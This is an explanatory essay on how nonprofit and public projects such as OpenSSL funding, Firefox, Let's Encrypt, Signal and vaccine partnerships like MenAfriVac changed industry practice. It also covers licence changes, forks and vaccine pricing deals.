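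The $4.15 billion figure is more reliable, but it measures what the software would cost rather than its value to users. That value is surely much greater, though nobody has a good way to estimate it.

### Heartbleed and the missing maintainers

About 5% of the developers in the Harvard data produced about 96% of the value to users. In April 2014 the public learned how few developers widely used software could depend on, when a flaw called Heartbleed was disclosed in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted the traffic of a large share of websites. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to check that the connection was alive, but it did not check the length the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

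The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about 17% of secure web servers were exposed. Banks and some of the world's richest technology companies relied on OpenSSL, but it had one full-time developer. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and also earned money from consulting.

A volunteer introduced the Heartbleed flaw, and the developer who reviewed the code missed it. More money might have bought a second reviewer, but it would not have guaranteed a better result. Two months before Heartbleed became public, Apple had fixed an equally basic error in its own encryption code. Heartbleed is therefore stronger evidence that companies were free-riding than that free-riding caused the flaw.

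Neither sort of licence would have helped, because even copyleft obliges companies only to share code, not to pay for its upkeep. Within three weeks, companies had formed something close to the consortium that Lerner and Tirole had described. About a dozen of them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support neglected projects, a tiny amount compared with what they saved by using the software. OpenSSL hired more developers.

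In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that someone had hidden a back door in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker had spent about two years helping the overworked volunteer who maintained the tool, until the volunteer shared control of it.

Governments have begun to pay for some of this work, notably Germany through its Sovereign Tech Agency. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), a study of the agency, tries to estimate how its projects would have fared without the money, though it describes measuring the effect of such funding as an emerging field.

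### Companies that changed their licences

In his memo, Valloppillil anticipated another weakness, which was that companies paying for open-source development to build a market might later turn to proprietary extensions to make money from it. Several software companies did something similar once their products had become popular.

Elastic, for example, developed Elasticsearch, a search program, under the Apache licence. It earned money from support, extra features and its own hosted version. Amazon, which already had the data centres and the customers, also offered Elasticsearch as a cloud service, and the licence let it do so without paying Elastic. In 2021 Elastic switched to terms that stopped cloud providers from selling the program as a service unless they published the code for the whole service or made a deal with Elastic.

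| Program | Company | Old licence | Change | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Elastic | Apache (permissive) | January 2021 | OpenSearch, led by Amazon |
| Terraform | HashiCorp | Mozilla (copyleft for individual files) | August 2023 | OpenTofu, led by smaller rivals of HashiCorp |
| Redis | Redis | BSD (permissive) | March 2024 | Valkey, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle |

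A fork is a separate version that other developers start from existing code. The companies could change the terms for new versions but could not withdraw the permission they had given for old ones, so competitors started their forks from the last free release. HashiCorp aimed its change less at the big cloud providers than at smaller companies selling services for Terraform, a tool engineers use to set up cloud systems. The Linux Foundation now hosts all three forks.

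The forks kept the software free, and in two cases they gave the cloud providers more say over it than before. The companies that had changed their licences may still have achieved their purpose. When Elastic added the Affero GPL as an option in 2024, its founder said the earlier licence change had worked because Amazon was now fully invested in its own version. Redis added the same licence in 2025. Large companies tend to avoid the Affero GPL because it could oblige them to publish their changes, so the licence, which was written to protect users' freedom, now also helps protect the sales of companies that adopt it.

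HashiCorp and Elastic could change their licence terms because they had secured the rights they needed from outside contributors, while the BSD licence let Redis include other people's code in a product with new restrictions. Linux can't be restricted in either way because it is under the GPL and has thousands of copyright holders. For a project that wants to stay free, spreading copyright among many contributors may matter as much as the text of the licence.

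### Whose method it became

In 2001 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux "a cancer". Microsoft joined the Linux Foundation in 2016, and it now contributes to open-source projects and publishes its own version of Linux. Sharing the code of basic software has become an industry norm, and rival companies routinely review one another's changes to the Linux kernel. By 2017 paid developers were writing more than 80% of kernel changes.

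Volunteers showed that strangers could build reliable software together over the internet before large companies backed the work. Apache led the web server market by 1996, and Microsoft was worried about Linux more than two years before IBM's Lou Gerstner promised to spend a billion dollars on it. Large companies had little reason to try this way of working on their own, but they later made it normal because it saved them money or hurt a competitor.

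Companies generally prefer permissive licences, which let them share code only when it suits them. Use of the GPL has declined since the 2010s, according to *GNU General Public License*, partly because people see it as an obstacle to commercial use.

For Stallman's movement this is at best a partial victory. The GNU Project explains its refusal to make exceptions for proprietary products by saying, "Maximizing the number of users is not our aim." It wanted people to be able to study and change the software they use. Billions of people now use Linux, but through phones whose software they can't easily replace and websites whose code they will never see.

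Even the companies closest to Linux follow the terms of its licence, the GPL, more reliably than its spirit. Red Hat, which IBM bought for $34 billion in 2019, sells a version of Linux to businesses. In 2023 it stopped publishing that version's full source code and gave it only to customers, as the GPL allows. The GPL also lets those customers pass the code on, but Red Hat's contract lets the company end the subscription of any customer who does.

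## Free tools that changed what the industry does by default: Firefox, Let's Encrypt and Signal

Like Linux, some of the tools that now encrypt websites and private messages came from small non-commercial projects and reached billions of people through large companies' products. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had already shown that such a project could change what large companies made, though Firefox later lost most of its users.

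### How Firefox loosened Microsoft's hold on the web

In the early 2000s about nine in ten people browsed the web with Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which came free with Windows. After beating its main rival, Netscape, Microsoft left Internet Explorer almost unchanged for five years. Many websites worked properly only in that browser, which gave people another reason to keep using it.

Former Netscape engineers and other open-source developers created the Mozilla Foundation in 2003 and released Firefox a year later. The browser blocked pop-up advertisements and could open several pages as tabs in one window, as the smaller browser Opera already did. People downloaded Firefox more than 100 million times within a year. In a court brief, Mozilla (2025) put Firefox's peak share of the American desktop browser market at 32%. Microsoft added tabs to Internet Explorer in 2006.

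Firefox's popularity also gave web developers a reason to follow the standards for how browsers should handle a page, instead of writing pages around the quirks of Internet Explorer. An online shop can ignore a browser that 2% of its customers use, but not one that 30% use. Pages that followed the standards also worked in Apple's Safari and, later, in Google's Chrome.

Chrome, launched in 2008, took users from Firefox as well as from Microsoft. It was fast, Google advertised it on its search page, and it came installed on Android phones. Mozilla had no phone or operating system to distribute Firefox through. According to Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*, Firefox's worldwide share fell from nearly 30% in 2009 to between 2.5% and 6%, depending on how it is measured. More than 200 million people still use it each month.

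With fewer users, Mozilla also has less influence over web standards. Microsoft stopped developing its own browser engine, the code that turns a web page's instructions into text and pictures, and adopted Google's. That leaves Google's, Apple's and Mozilla's as the only major engines. A developer who tests a site only in Chrome can now shut out Firefox users, much as developers once did by testing only in Internet Explorer.

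### Mozilla's income from Google

Mozilla gives Firefox away and earns most of its money by making Google the default search engine. Its revenue grew from $52.9 million in 2005 to $314.1 million in 2013, when Google supplied 90% of its royalties, according to Internet News' *Mozilla 2013 Revenue Reported at $314 Million* (2014). By 2022 revenue had nearly doubled to about $593 million, even though people were leaving Firefox. The growth probably came from the rising value of search advertising.

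In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States. Users complained, searched less and changed the setting, and some stopped using Firefox. Mozilla went back to Google in 2017. In 2021 and 2022 it tested Microsoft's Bing by switching some users to it. Of these users, 35.5% changed the setting, mostly back to Google. The rest kept Bing but accounted for far fewer searches and ad clicks than those who went back to Google.

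In August 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others for default placement. The Justice Department wanted to ban the payments for ten years. Mozilla, which had an interest in keeping them, said a ban would remove about 85% of its American revenue. Its best argument relied on the government's own evidence: independent browsers supplied only 2.3% of Google's US search traffic, and a government expert estimated that banning payments to them would shift just 0.6% of the market to other search engines.

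In his September 2025 decision on remedies, Mehta let Google keep Chrome but ordered an end to exclusive deals, according to Michigan Public's *In a major antitrust ruling, a judge lets Google keep Chrome* (2025). Google can still pay for default placement in contracts of up to a year, iClarified's *Judge Preserves Apple's Multi-Billion Dollar Google Search Deal in Antitrust Ruling* (2025) reported. It cannot stop browsers from offering or promoting other search engines and AI services, a change Mozilla welcomed in *Defending an open web*.

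Eugene Kimmelman, a former Justice Department antitrust official, objects that the judge found the payments central to the illegal conduct and then allowed them to continue. Belfiore (2026) reports in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* that the department asked an appeals court in August 2026 to ban the payments. Mozilla warned that a ban could force it to leave the browser market, according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

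Mozilla, a charity founded to stop Microsoft from controlling the web, now depends on money from Google. But that money also paid for work outside Firefox, including the start of Let's Encrypt.

### What a web certificate does, and who decides which ones count

Encryption alone can't protect someone who opens their bank's website over a café's wifi, because whoever runs the network could pose as the bank and set up their own encrypted connection. The bank's server therefore sends a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to a public key. Only a server with the matching private key can complete the connection. An organisation called a certificate authority digitally signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

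Browsers and operating systems contain lists of the certificate authorities they trust. Anyone can set up a new authority, but until it is on those lists, visitors to its customers' sites will see an alarming warning. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla therefore control entry to the business. Their approval takes years to have its full effect because many people use old phones with old lists.

*Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the service, describes how they got round this. Mozilla staff had been working on a free, automated certificate authority. A group from the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights charity, was designing a way to issue certificates automatically. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service.

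ISRG considered buying a root, the master key by which browsers recognise a certificate authority. One that browsers already trusted would have cost between $1 million and $8 million, and ISRG made a few offers but did not complete a purchase. In October 2014 it reached an agreement with IdenTrust, a company that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust signed a certificate for Let's Encrypt, so a browser could follow the signatures from a website to Let's Encrypt and then to IdenTrust, which was on the browser's list of trusted authorities.

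Let's Encrypt issued its first trusted certificate in September 2015, but its own root was not on all the major lists of trusted roots until August 2018. In a tenth-anniversary post, ISRG (2025) acknowledged that it could not have launched the service without IdenTrust, which had little obvious reason to help a charity give away millions of certificates.

### Issuing a certificate without people

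In mid-2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering one domain. Prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated the certificates identically. StartCom offered free certificates for non-commercial use, but it charged to cancel them, which many sites had to do after Heartbleed exposed their keys.

The work of installing certificates also discouraged people. It often took administrators more than an hour, and they had to repeat it every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before their owners renewed them.

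Let's Encrypt replaced this work with a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), which lets a program on the website's server do everything. For a site called shop.example, it works as follows:

1. The program creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt as an account.
2. It orders a certificate for shop.example.
3. Let's Encrypt sends back a random string of characters and a choice of tests.
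4. The program puts the string in a file at a set address on shop.example and reports that the file is ready.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string is there, the applicant controls the site.
6. The program sends the public key that the website will use, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.
7. The program installs the certificate. Before it expires, the program orders another one in the same way.

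An applicant can also pass the test by adding the string to the domain's entry in the internet's address directory. Let's Encrypt requires this for a certificate that covers every subdomain, since it proves control of the entire domain. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal. Let's Encrypt's certificates have always lasted 90 days, and it advises replacing them after about 60 days.

The test proves only that the applicant controls the domain at that moment. An attacker who can divert internet traffic may be able to pass it, so Let's Encrypt began checking from several places at once. In 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that one kind of test let customers of some hosting companies get certificates for other people's domains, and Let's Encrypt withdrew that test. A certificate was never evidence that a site's owner was honest. Fraudsters can get valid certificates for sites they own,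 and critics have complained about this.

Automation kept the service cheap to run. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018 and had 13 full-time staff in May 2019. Its certificates covered 155 million domain names in January 2019, so it spent about two cents per name a year, not counting donated services. Companies supplied 83% of its funding in 2018 and individuals 3%.

Free certificates also made automation more useful. A hosting company with a million small customers could hardly have paid for a certificate for each one, but it could turn on a free service for all of them. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that in the service's first year, the hosting companies OVH, Shopify and Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, accounted for 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. Many of those sites' owners probably never noticed the change.

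Earlier attempts to give websites free certificates or something similar had mostly failed. One of them, DANE, became a published standard in 2012, but websites gained nothing from using it until browsers supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it until websites used it. Let's Encrypt worked in existing browsers from its first day because of IdenTrust's signature.

### How much of the change was due to Let's Encrypt

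ISRG's *2025 Annual Report* says that 39% of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt began. The anniversary post puts the starting figure below 30%, and says that the worldwide share reached about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there. The US share is close to 95%.

Let's Encrypt was directly responsible for only a small part of this rise. People spend most of their time on popular sites, and those mostly bought their certificates elsewhere. In September 2019 Let's Encrypt's certificates secured 3.7% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version.

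Large companies had another reason to encrypt. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. Aertsen and colleagues describe an "encryption rush" after his disclosures. By late 2016 more than half of page loads were encrypted, although Let's Encrypt covered only about 2% of domains. Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, also started giving its customers free encryption in 2014.

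The effect on the number of encrypted sites was much greater. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019.

| Where the sites got their certificates | September 2015 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 62,142 | 20,362 |
| Let's Encrypt | 0 | 30,229 |
| Comodo, renamed Sectigo in 2018 | 17,624 | 32,059 |
| DigiCert, including the Symantec brands it bought in 2017 | 25,367 | 21,372 |
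| All others | 36,356 | 37,465 |

About 41,800 of these sites started using encryption, and Let's Encrypt's total equals nearly three-quarters of that number. This may overstate its effect, since some of its users had switched from a commercial seller and others might have bought a certificate anyway. But the sample leaves out the sites that Let's Encrypt helped most. In its first year, 98% of its certificates went to domains outside the million most popular.

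The effect of browser warnings is the hardest to separate from that of Let's Encrypt. In 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "not secure", and in 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. This put pressure on site owners who had ignored the free certificates. However, Google would have found it much harder to label millions of small sites as insecure if a certificate had cost each of them $178 a year. The warnings and Let's Encrypt probably achieved more together than either could have alone.

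The number of sites that Let's Encrypt serves has become a poor measure of its effect. It rose from 492 million to 762 million in one year, according to the 2025 report, while the encrypted share of page loads worldwide barely moved. ISRG attributes its recent growth mostly to the growth of the web.

### How sellers responded, and why certificates now expire sooner

The largest sellers did not cut their list prices in response, and the average for the same five brands rose slightly from 2015 to about $185 in 2019. They kept many large customers, who often wanted a certificate that also confirmed the company's legal identity. In 2019, 83% of the hundred most popular sites had one, although research had found that visitors didn't notice the difference.

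Comodo first tried to register "Let's Encrypt" as its own trademark but dropped the applications in 2016 after ISRG complained publicly. It also began supplying free certificates through cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites. By January 2019 these covered 45 million domain names, against 124 million for Let's Encrypt in the same count. ACME became an official internet standard in 2019, and DigiCert and Sectigo now sell certificates through it, while Google provides them for free.

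The industry's limit on how long a certificate can last has also moved towards Let's Encrypt's original 90 days, and will soon be shorter than that.

| From | Longest lifetime allowed | Let's Encrypt's default |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60 months | Not yet operating |
| 2015 | 39 months | 90 days |
| 2018 | 825 days | 90 days |
| 2020 | 398 days | 90 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days, from February 2027 |
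| March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days, from February 2028 |

A short lifetime limits the damage if somebody steals a private key or a domain changes hands. A certificate authority can cancel a certificate early, but browsers don't reliably detect the cancellation. But a 47-day certificate, replaced two-thirds of the way through its lifetime, needs renewing about twelve times a year, which is too often for most companies to do by hand.

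Let's Encrypt had shown that frequent renewal was manageable. In 2019, only 2.2% of the popular sites using it had an expired certificate, compared with 3.9% of all encrypted sites, even though its certificates needed renewing more often. But Apple's market power did more to change the rule. Ivan Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web encryption, recounts that Apple imposed the 398-day limit in 2020 after certificate sellers refused to accept shorter lifetimes.

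The 47-day limit met much less resistance. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records the vote at the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on their rules. Apple proposed the change, and Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed it. All four browser makers and 25 certificate authorities voted in favour. Five abstained, including IdenTrust, and none voted against. ISRG is not listed among the voters.

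By then, the certificate sellers were also selling software to manage certificates. A bank with thousands of certificates needs such software to keep track of them, and shorter lifetimes make it harder to do without. In *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, DigiCert's Davidson (2025) described the new limit as "making automation essential". DigiCert and Sectigo both sell tools for automating certificate management.

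The web now depends heavily on one charity, ISRG. In January 2022 a technical error forced Let's Encrypt to cancel about two million certificates, and Let's Encrypt has since extended ACME so that it can notify websites to renew early. ISRG also worries that sponsors may forget to fund a service that works so well nobody thinks about it.

### Signal and the encryption inside WhatsApp

Web encryption protects a message on its way to a company's server, but the company can still read it there. End-to-end encryption keeps the keys only on the sender's and recipient's devices. Tools for this existed in the 1990s, but few people outside technical circles used them.

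In 2013, Moxie Marlinspike and Trevor Perrin designed what became the Signal Protocol for a messaging app that Marlinspike's small group, Open Whisper Systems, gave away. Older encrypted chat systems usually needed both people to be online to start a conversation. With the Signal Protocol, each phone leaves a supply of public keys on the server in advance, so a friend can send the first encrypted message while the phone is off. The protocol also changes the key with every message. Someone who steals the current key can't use it to read earlier messages, and loses access to later ones once the two people have exchanged new keys.

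Signal's developers worked with engineers at WhatsApp, which Facebook bought in 2014, to add Signal's encryption protocol to the app. By April 2016 WhatsApp had turned it on for all its users, more than one billion people, without their having to do anything. Facebook Messenger and Skype also adopted the protocol, but at first only as an option, which most people never switched on. Messenger began making it the default in December 2023. Google uses the protocol in its Messages app. Signal's code carries a copyleft licence, but the protocol's designers put the specifications in the public domain, so a company can write its own version.

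Between 2013 and 2016, Open Whisper Systems received about $3 million from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances. In 2018 Brian Acton, a WhatsApp founder who had left after disagreements with Facebook over advertising, helped set up the nonprofit Signal Foundation. He started it with $50 million and by the end of that year had lent it about $105 million without interest, so some of the fortune he made by selling WhatsApp went to a competitor. Signal also asks its users for donations. In 2023 it expected to need about $50 million a year by 2025, many times what Let's Encrypt cost in 2018, because it has to carry messages and calls and develop apps for several kinds of device.

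WhatsApp did not copy Signal's limits on collecting user data. Encryption hides the content of a message but not who sent it, to whom or when. In 2016 a US grand jury demanded Signal's records on a user, and Signal could supply only the time the account was created and the date it last connected. WhatsApp keeps much more, and in August 2016, four months after completing its encryption, it announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some information about their activity with Facebook. In 2018 Signal began hiding the sender's identity from its own servers for many messages.

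### What rivals gained by copying

WhatsApp lost little by encrypting messages, because it did not sell advertisements based on what people wrote. It could also tell governments that it was unable to hand over the messages' contents. But collecting less data about who talked to whom would have made WhatsApp less useful to Facebook, which earned nearly all its money from advertising.

Browser makers and hosting companies gained from Let's Encrypt without giving up any business. Encryption stops internet providers from inserting advertisements into web pages or recording what people read there. This made the web safer for Google's customers and kept other companies from collecting information that Google could still collect. Certificate sellers, which had the most to lose, were the slowest to change.

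Firefox blocked trackers, which advertisers use to follow people from site to site. Apple adopted a similar policy for Safari and thanked Mozilla for a policy that had "served as inspiration for ours". Apple makes most of its money from devices, so blocking trackers cost it little and gave it a selling point. Google said in 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, the small files that many trackers rely on, within two years. It postponed the change several times and then abandoned it. Google was reluctant to lose revenue, but regulators and publishers had also objected, partly because they feared that the change would strengthen Google's own advertising business.

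Copying by competitors also affected the three nonprofits differently. Let's Encrypt does not need customers' money, so a free certificate from Google saves it some work. When WhatsApp adopted Signal's encryption, people had one less reason to switch to Signal, which is of little use to someone whose friends all use another app. Mozilla had the most to lose, because its income depends on how many people search through Firefox, and every feature that Chrome or Safari copied gave people one less reason to use Firefox.

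## Public money and private factories: vaccines

WhatsApp could adopt Signal's encryption because its engineers had a published specification and the skills to follow it. Publishing a vaccine recipe achieves much less, because somebody still has to test the vaccine on thousands of people, build a factory that regulators will approve and find a buyer for the doses. Public bodies and charities rarely do all of this themselves, so their influence over a vaccine depends largely on the terms they can negotiate with a company.

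### From the laboratory to the injection

| Stage | What it involves | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding a harmless part or form of a germ that trains the immune system | Governments and charities, through universities and public laboratories |
| Trials | Testing safety on dozens of people, then doses on hundreds, then protection on thousands | Companies; for diseases of poor countries, often charities and governments |
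| Approval | Showing a regulator the trial results and the factory | The company that applies; taxpayers cover part of the regulator's costs |
| Manufacture | Building the factory, then making and testing every batch | Companies, sometimes with public grants |
| Purchase | Buying the doses and giving them to people | Governments and insurers; in poorer countries, mostly Gavi, with a contribution from the country itself |

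Developing a vaccine costs a company an estimated $500 million to $750 million in total, according to *Challenges and Opportunities While Developing a Group A Meningococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (Kulkarni, Socquet and colleagues, 2015). A company can recover that by selling a vaccine for a disease that worries rich countries. A vaccine for a disease confined to poor countries may need trials and a factory just as expensive, but the people who need it have little money.

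Vaccine manufacturing is also hard to copy. Makers grow most vaccines in living cells or bacteria, and a small change in the process can alter the product. Regulators therefore approve a particular process in a particular factory as well as a formula. The Serum Institute of India faced this requirement with MenAfriVac, a meningitis vaccine for Africa. A Dutch company had supplied the main ingredient for the trials, and the institute then learned to make it. Laboratory tests found no difference between the two versions, but India's regulator required more animal tests and another clinical trial before accepting the new one.

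### Polio: an unpatented vaccine and a bad batch

The March of Dimes, then called the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, came closer than most charities to paying for everything. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness his doctors diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938. It raised much of its money in small donations and paid for Jonas Salk's research at the University of Pittsburgh. Salk grew poliovirus in monkey cells there and killed it with formaldehyde.

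In 1954 the foundation organised a field trial involving about 1.8 million American schoolchildren. Its first plan was to vaccinate second-graders whose parents agreed and compare them with first- and third-graders. Critics pointed out that doctors would know which children had been vaccinated, and that families who volunteered might differ from those who did not. Some areas kept this design, but others gave half the volunteers a placebo without telling doctors or families which children had received it. In the placebo areas, 28 of every 100,000 vaccinated children developed polio, against 71 of every 100,000 who got the placebo. The vaccine prevented a larger share of paralytic cases, roughly 80% to 90%.

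Drug companies had little reason to keep making a vaccine that might fail its trial, so the foundation ordered about $9 million worth before it knew the results. Doses were ready when the government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, a few hours after the results came out.

That evening the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Salk who owned the patent. Salk said that the people did, and added, "Could you patent the sun?" The foundation's lawyers had looked into patenting the vaccine and doubted that it was novel enough. Any company that satisfied the regulator could make it, and five received licences that day.

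One of the five companies, Cutter Laboratories in California, shipped about 120,000 doses containing live virus. They paralysed 51 of the children who received them and 113 people who caught the virus from those children. Ten people died. Salk's method of killing the virus with formaldehyde had worked in his laboratory, but in a factory's large tanks, clumps of cell debris could shield the virus from the chemical. Many of Cutter's batches had failed its own safety tests, but the government did not require companies to report failures. When it licensed the vaccine, the government had also dropped the field trial's rule that manufacturers produce several safe batches in a row.

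The government halted vaccinations, tightened the tests and enlarged the office that regulated vaccines. Reported polio cases in the United States fell from about 38,000 in 1954 to 5,500 in 1957. Although the vaccine had no patent, federal prosecutors charged five manufacturers in 1958 with fixing the prices they offered to public buyers. A court acquitted them the following year.

The foundation created a market, probably years before companies would have done so alone. It had less effect on the industry's norms. Drug companies kept patenting vaccines whenever they could, and stricter testing became normal because of Cutter's failure, not the foundation's example. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but made it pay damages anyway, which gave American companies a new reason to avoid vaccines.

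### MenAfriVac: choosing the price first

In 1996 and 1997 an epidemic of group A meningitis swept the "meningitis belt", which runs across Africa south of the Sahara. Kulkarni and colleagues give more than 180,000 reported cases, while *A Vaccine Meets Its Promise* (Sambo, Chan and colleagues, 2015) gives more than 250,000. The existing vaccine did not protect children under two, and its protection of older people soon faded. In 2001 the Gates Foundation granted $70 million to the Meningitis Vaccine Project, a partnership between the World Health Organization (WHO) and PATH, a global health nonprofit in Seattle.

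African health officials told the project that a new vaccine had to cost less than $0.50 a dose, or their countries could not afford to keep using it. This price was plausible. *From Epidemic Meningitis Vaccines for Africa to the Meningitis Vaccine Project* describes an earlier feasibility study that put an American manufacturer's cost at between $0.35 and $1.35 a dose for 25 million to 50 million doses a year. A company that already had a suitable factory might manage $0.20.

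The Meningitis Vaccine Project expected to work with a large drug company, and two made proposals. Both wanted a large upfront investment and about $2.00 a dose, with the price rising steeply if the project bought fewer than 25 million doses a year. Talks ended in 2002. *The Evolution of the Meningitis Vaccine Project* (Tiffay, Jodar and colleagues, 2015) attributes the failure to the low price the project wanted, 50 cents a dose, and to competition from other projects in the companies' laboratories. That price might have covered the cost of making the vaccine, but the companies could earn far more by having the same scientists work on vaccines for rich countries.

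The project then put the vaccine together itself, with help from several suppliers. The Dutch company SynCo Bio Partners would provide the sugar that coats the bacterium and later teach another manufacturer to make it. The Serum Institute, chosen after a review of five manufacturers, would produce the vaccine. The project also needed a way to attach the sugar to a protein, a step called conjugation that enables the vaccine to give young children lasting protection. A European biotechnology company agreed to supply the method, worked with the project for almost a year and then withdrew.

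The replacement method came from a laboratory at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). PATH obtained a non-exclusive licence from the NIH at negligible cost and passed the rights to the Serum Institute, whose scientists went to the FDA to learn the method. *Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic* describes the finished vaccine as having "no patents", but Kulkarni and colleagues report that patents protected the FDA's method almost everywhere except Africa. The patents did no harm because their public owner licensed them cheaply.

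| | Contributed | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis Vaccine Project | About $37m for trials, $3m for regulatory work and $6.25m for development; technology and expert advice | A price below $0.50 for public buyers, 25 million doses a year, and first call on early supplies for the meningitis belt |
| Serum Institute | $7.4m for its factory, plus staff time | Skill in making conjugate vaccines, contacts with international buyers, and sales |

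Lawyers took two years to finish the main contract, and in the meantime both sides worked as if they had signed it. The Serum Institute expected little profit at 50 cents, but it wanted to learn conjugation, which it has since used in vaccines against pneumonia and other types of meningitis. Technology transfer was therefore part of what the company received in return for its work, although public funders often describe it as a concession they win from companies.

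WHO approved MenAfriVac for purchase by United Nations agencies in June 2010. That December, Burkina Faso vaccinated more than 10 million people in ten days. Demand soon passed 50 million doses a year, twice the contracted amount. PATH's *Lining up for hope—and a meningitis vaccine* reports that more than 284 million people have been vaccinated and that group A meningitis has nearly disappeared wherever countries introduced the vaccine. Participants in the project wrote most of these accounts, but the near disappearance of a disease that had caused recurring epidemics for a century is hard to explain without the vaccine.

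The project's $70 million grant was far below the $500 million or more usually estimated for developing a vaccine. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the project's efficiency, because industry estimates generally include the cost of vaccines that fail, and the project started with a technique that had already worked against another type of meningitis in Britain. Even so, the project produced a vaccine that large companies had declined to make, at a quarter of the price they had proposed.

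Critics had predicted "a poor vaccine for the poor", but MenAfriVac became the first internationally approved vaccine developed outside the large drug companies. The same partners later made MenFive, which protects against five types of meningitis (Hausdorff and Regan, 2024, *A new vaccine could stop meningitis epidemics in Africa—for good*). The large companies did not adopt 50-cent pricing, but they now had a competitor that could make advanced vaccines cheaply.

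### What a promise to buy is worth

A public buyer can also lower the price of a vaccine by agreeing to buy it before the manufacturer has built its factory, an arrangement called an advance purchase commitment.

A company must spend $60 million on a factory, after which each dose costs $1 to make. Donors may pay for 100 million doses or for only 20 million, and the company considers the two equally likely. It will build the factory if it expects an average profit of $15 million. Without a commitment, it has to charge $2.25 a dose. If a buyer promises to pay for 100 million doses, it can charge $1.75.

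| Invented example | No commitment, $2.25 a dose | Commitment to 100 million doses, $1.75 a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Company's result if countries want 100 million doses | $65m profit | $15m profit |
| Company's result if they want 20 million | $35m loss | $15m profit |
| Buyer's bill if countries want 100 million doses | $225m | $175m |
| Buyer's bill if they want 20 million | $45m | $175m |

The company's average profit is the same in both columns, but the buyer has taken over the risk. The buyer saves $50 million if countries want all the doses and overspends by $130 million if they don't. This is a good bargain when the company mainly worries about whether donors will find the money, because donors can settle that themselves. An unconditional promise is risky when nobody knows whether the vaccine will work, so many contracts oblige the buyer to pay only if regulators approve the vaccine,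 which leaves the scientific risk with the company.

The best-known commitment of this type concerned pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Manufacturers agreed to supply poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund topped up the price of early doses to $7. The first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had already developed their vaccines for rich countries, so the money paid for extra factory capacity more than for invention. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that donors were overpaying. The Serum Institute later entered the market at $2 a dose with a conjugate vaccine, a type it had learned to make for MenAfriVac.

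### Covid-19: a no-profit pledge beside two very profitable vaccines

In April 2020 the University of Oxford was starting trials of a Covid-19 vaccine but could not make it in bulk. Its published policy favoured free, non-exclusive licences during the pandemic, but it gave exclusive rights to AstraZeneca, which could run worldwide trials and organise manufacturing. In return, AstraZeneca promised not to profit from the vaccine while the pandemic lasted, and never to profit from sales to poorer countries.

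The other two vaccines in the table use mRNA, a strand of genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a piece of the virus.

| | Oxford–AstraZeneca | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per dose in the first US contract | About $4, including development | $19.50 | About $15, plus $955m of separate development funding |
| Price per dose to the EU, as a Belgian minister disclosed in December 2020 | €1.78 | €12 | $18 |
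| Protection against symptomatic illness in a large trial | About 75% | 95% | 94% |
| The company's sales of the vaccine in 2021 | $4.0bn | $36.8bn (Pfizer) | $17.7bn |

AstraZeneca and its licensed manufacturers had released about 2.5 billion doses of the vaccine by the end of 2021, and roughly two-thirds went to low- and lower-middle-income countries. It needed only an ordinary refrigerator, which helped in places without the freezers that the Pfizer vaccine at first required. Rich countries preferred other vaccines despite its low price. It gave less protection in trials and caused rare but sometimes fatal blood clots. Several governments restricted it to older people as a result, and the United States never authorised it.

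The pledge was also less strict than it sounded. South Africa agreed to pay the Serum Institute $5.25 a dose, about two and a half times the European price. AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a public institute in Brazil, set July 2021 as the end of the pandemic unless the company judged that the pandemic was continuing. In November 2021 AstraZeneca began to take what it called a modest profit on new contracts, but not on sales to the poorest countries.

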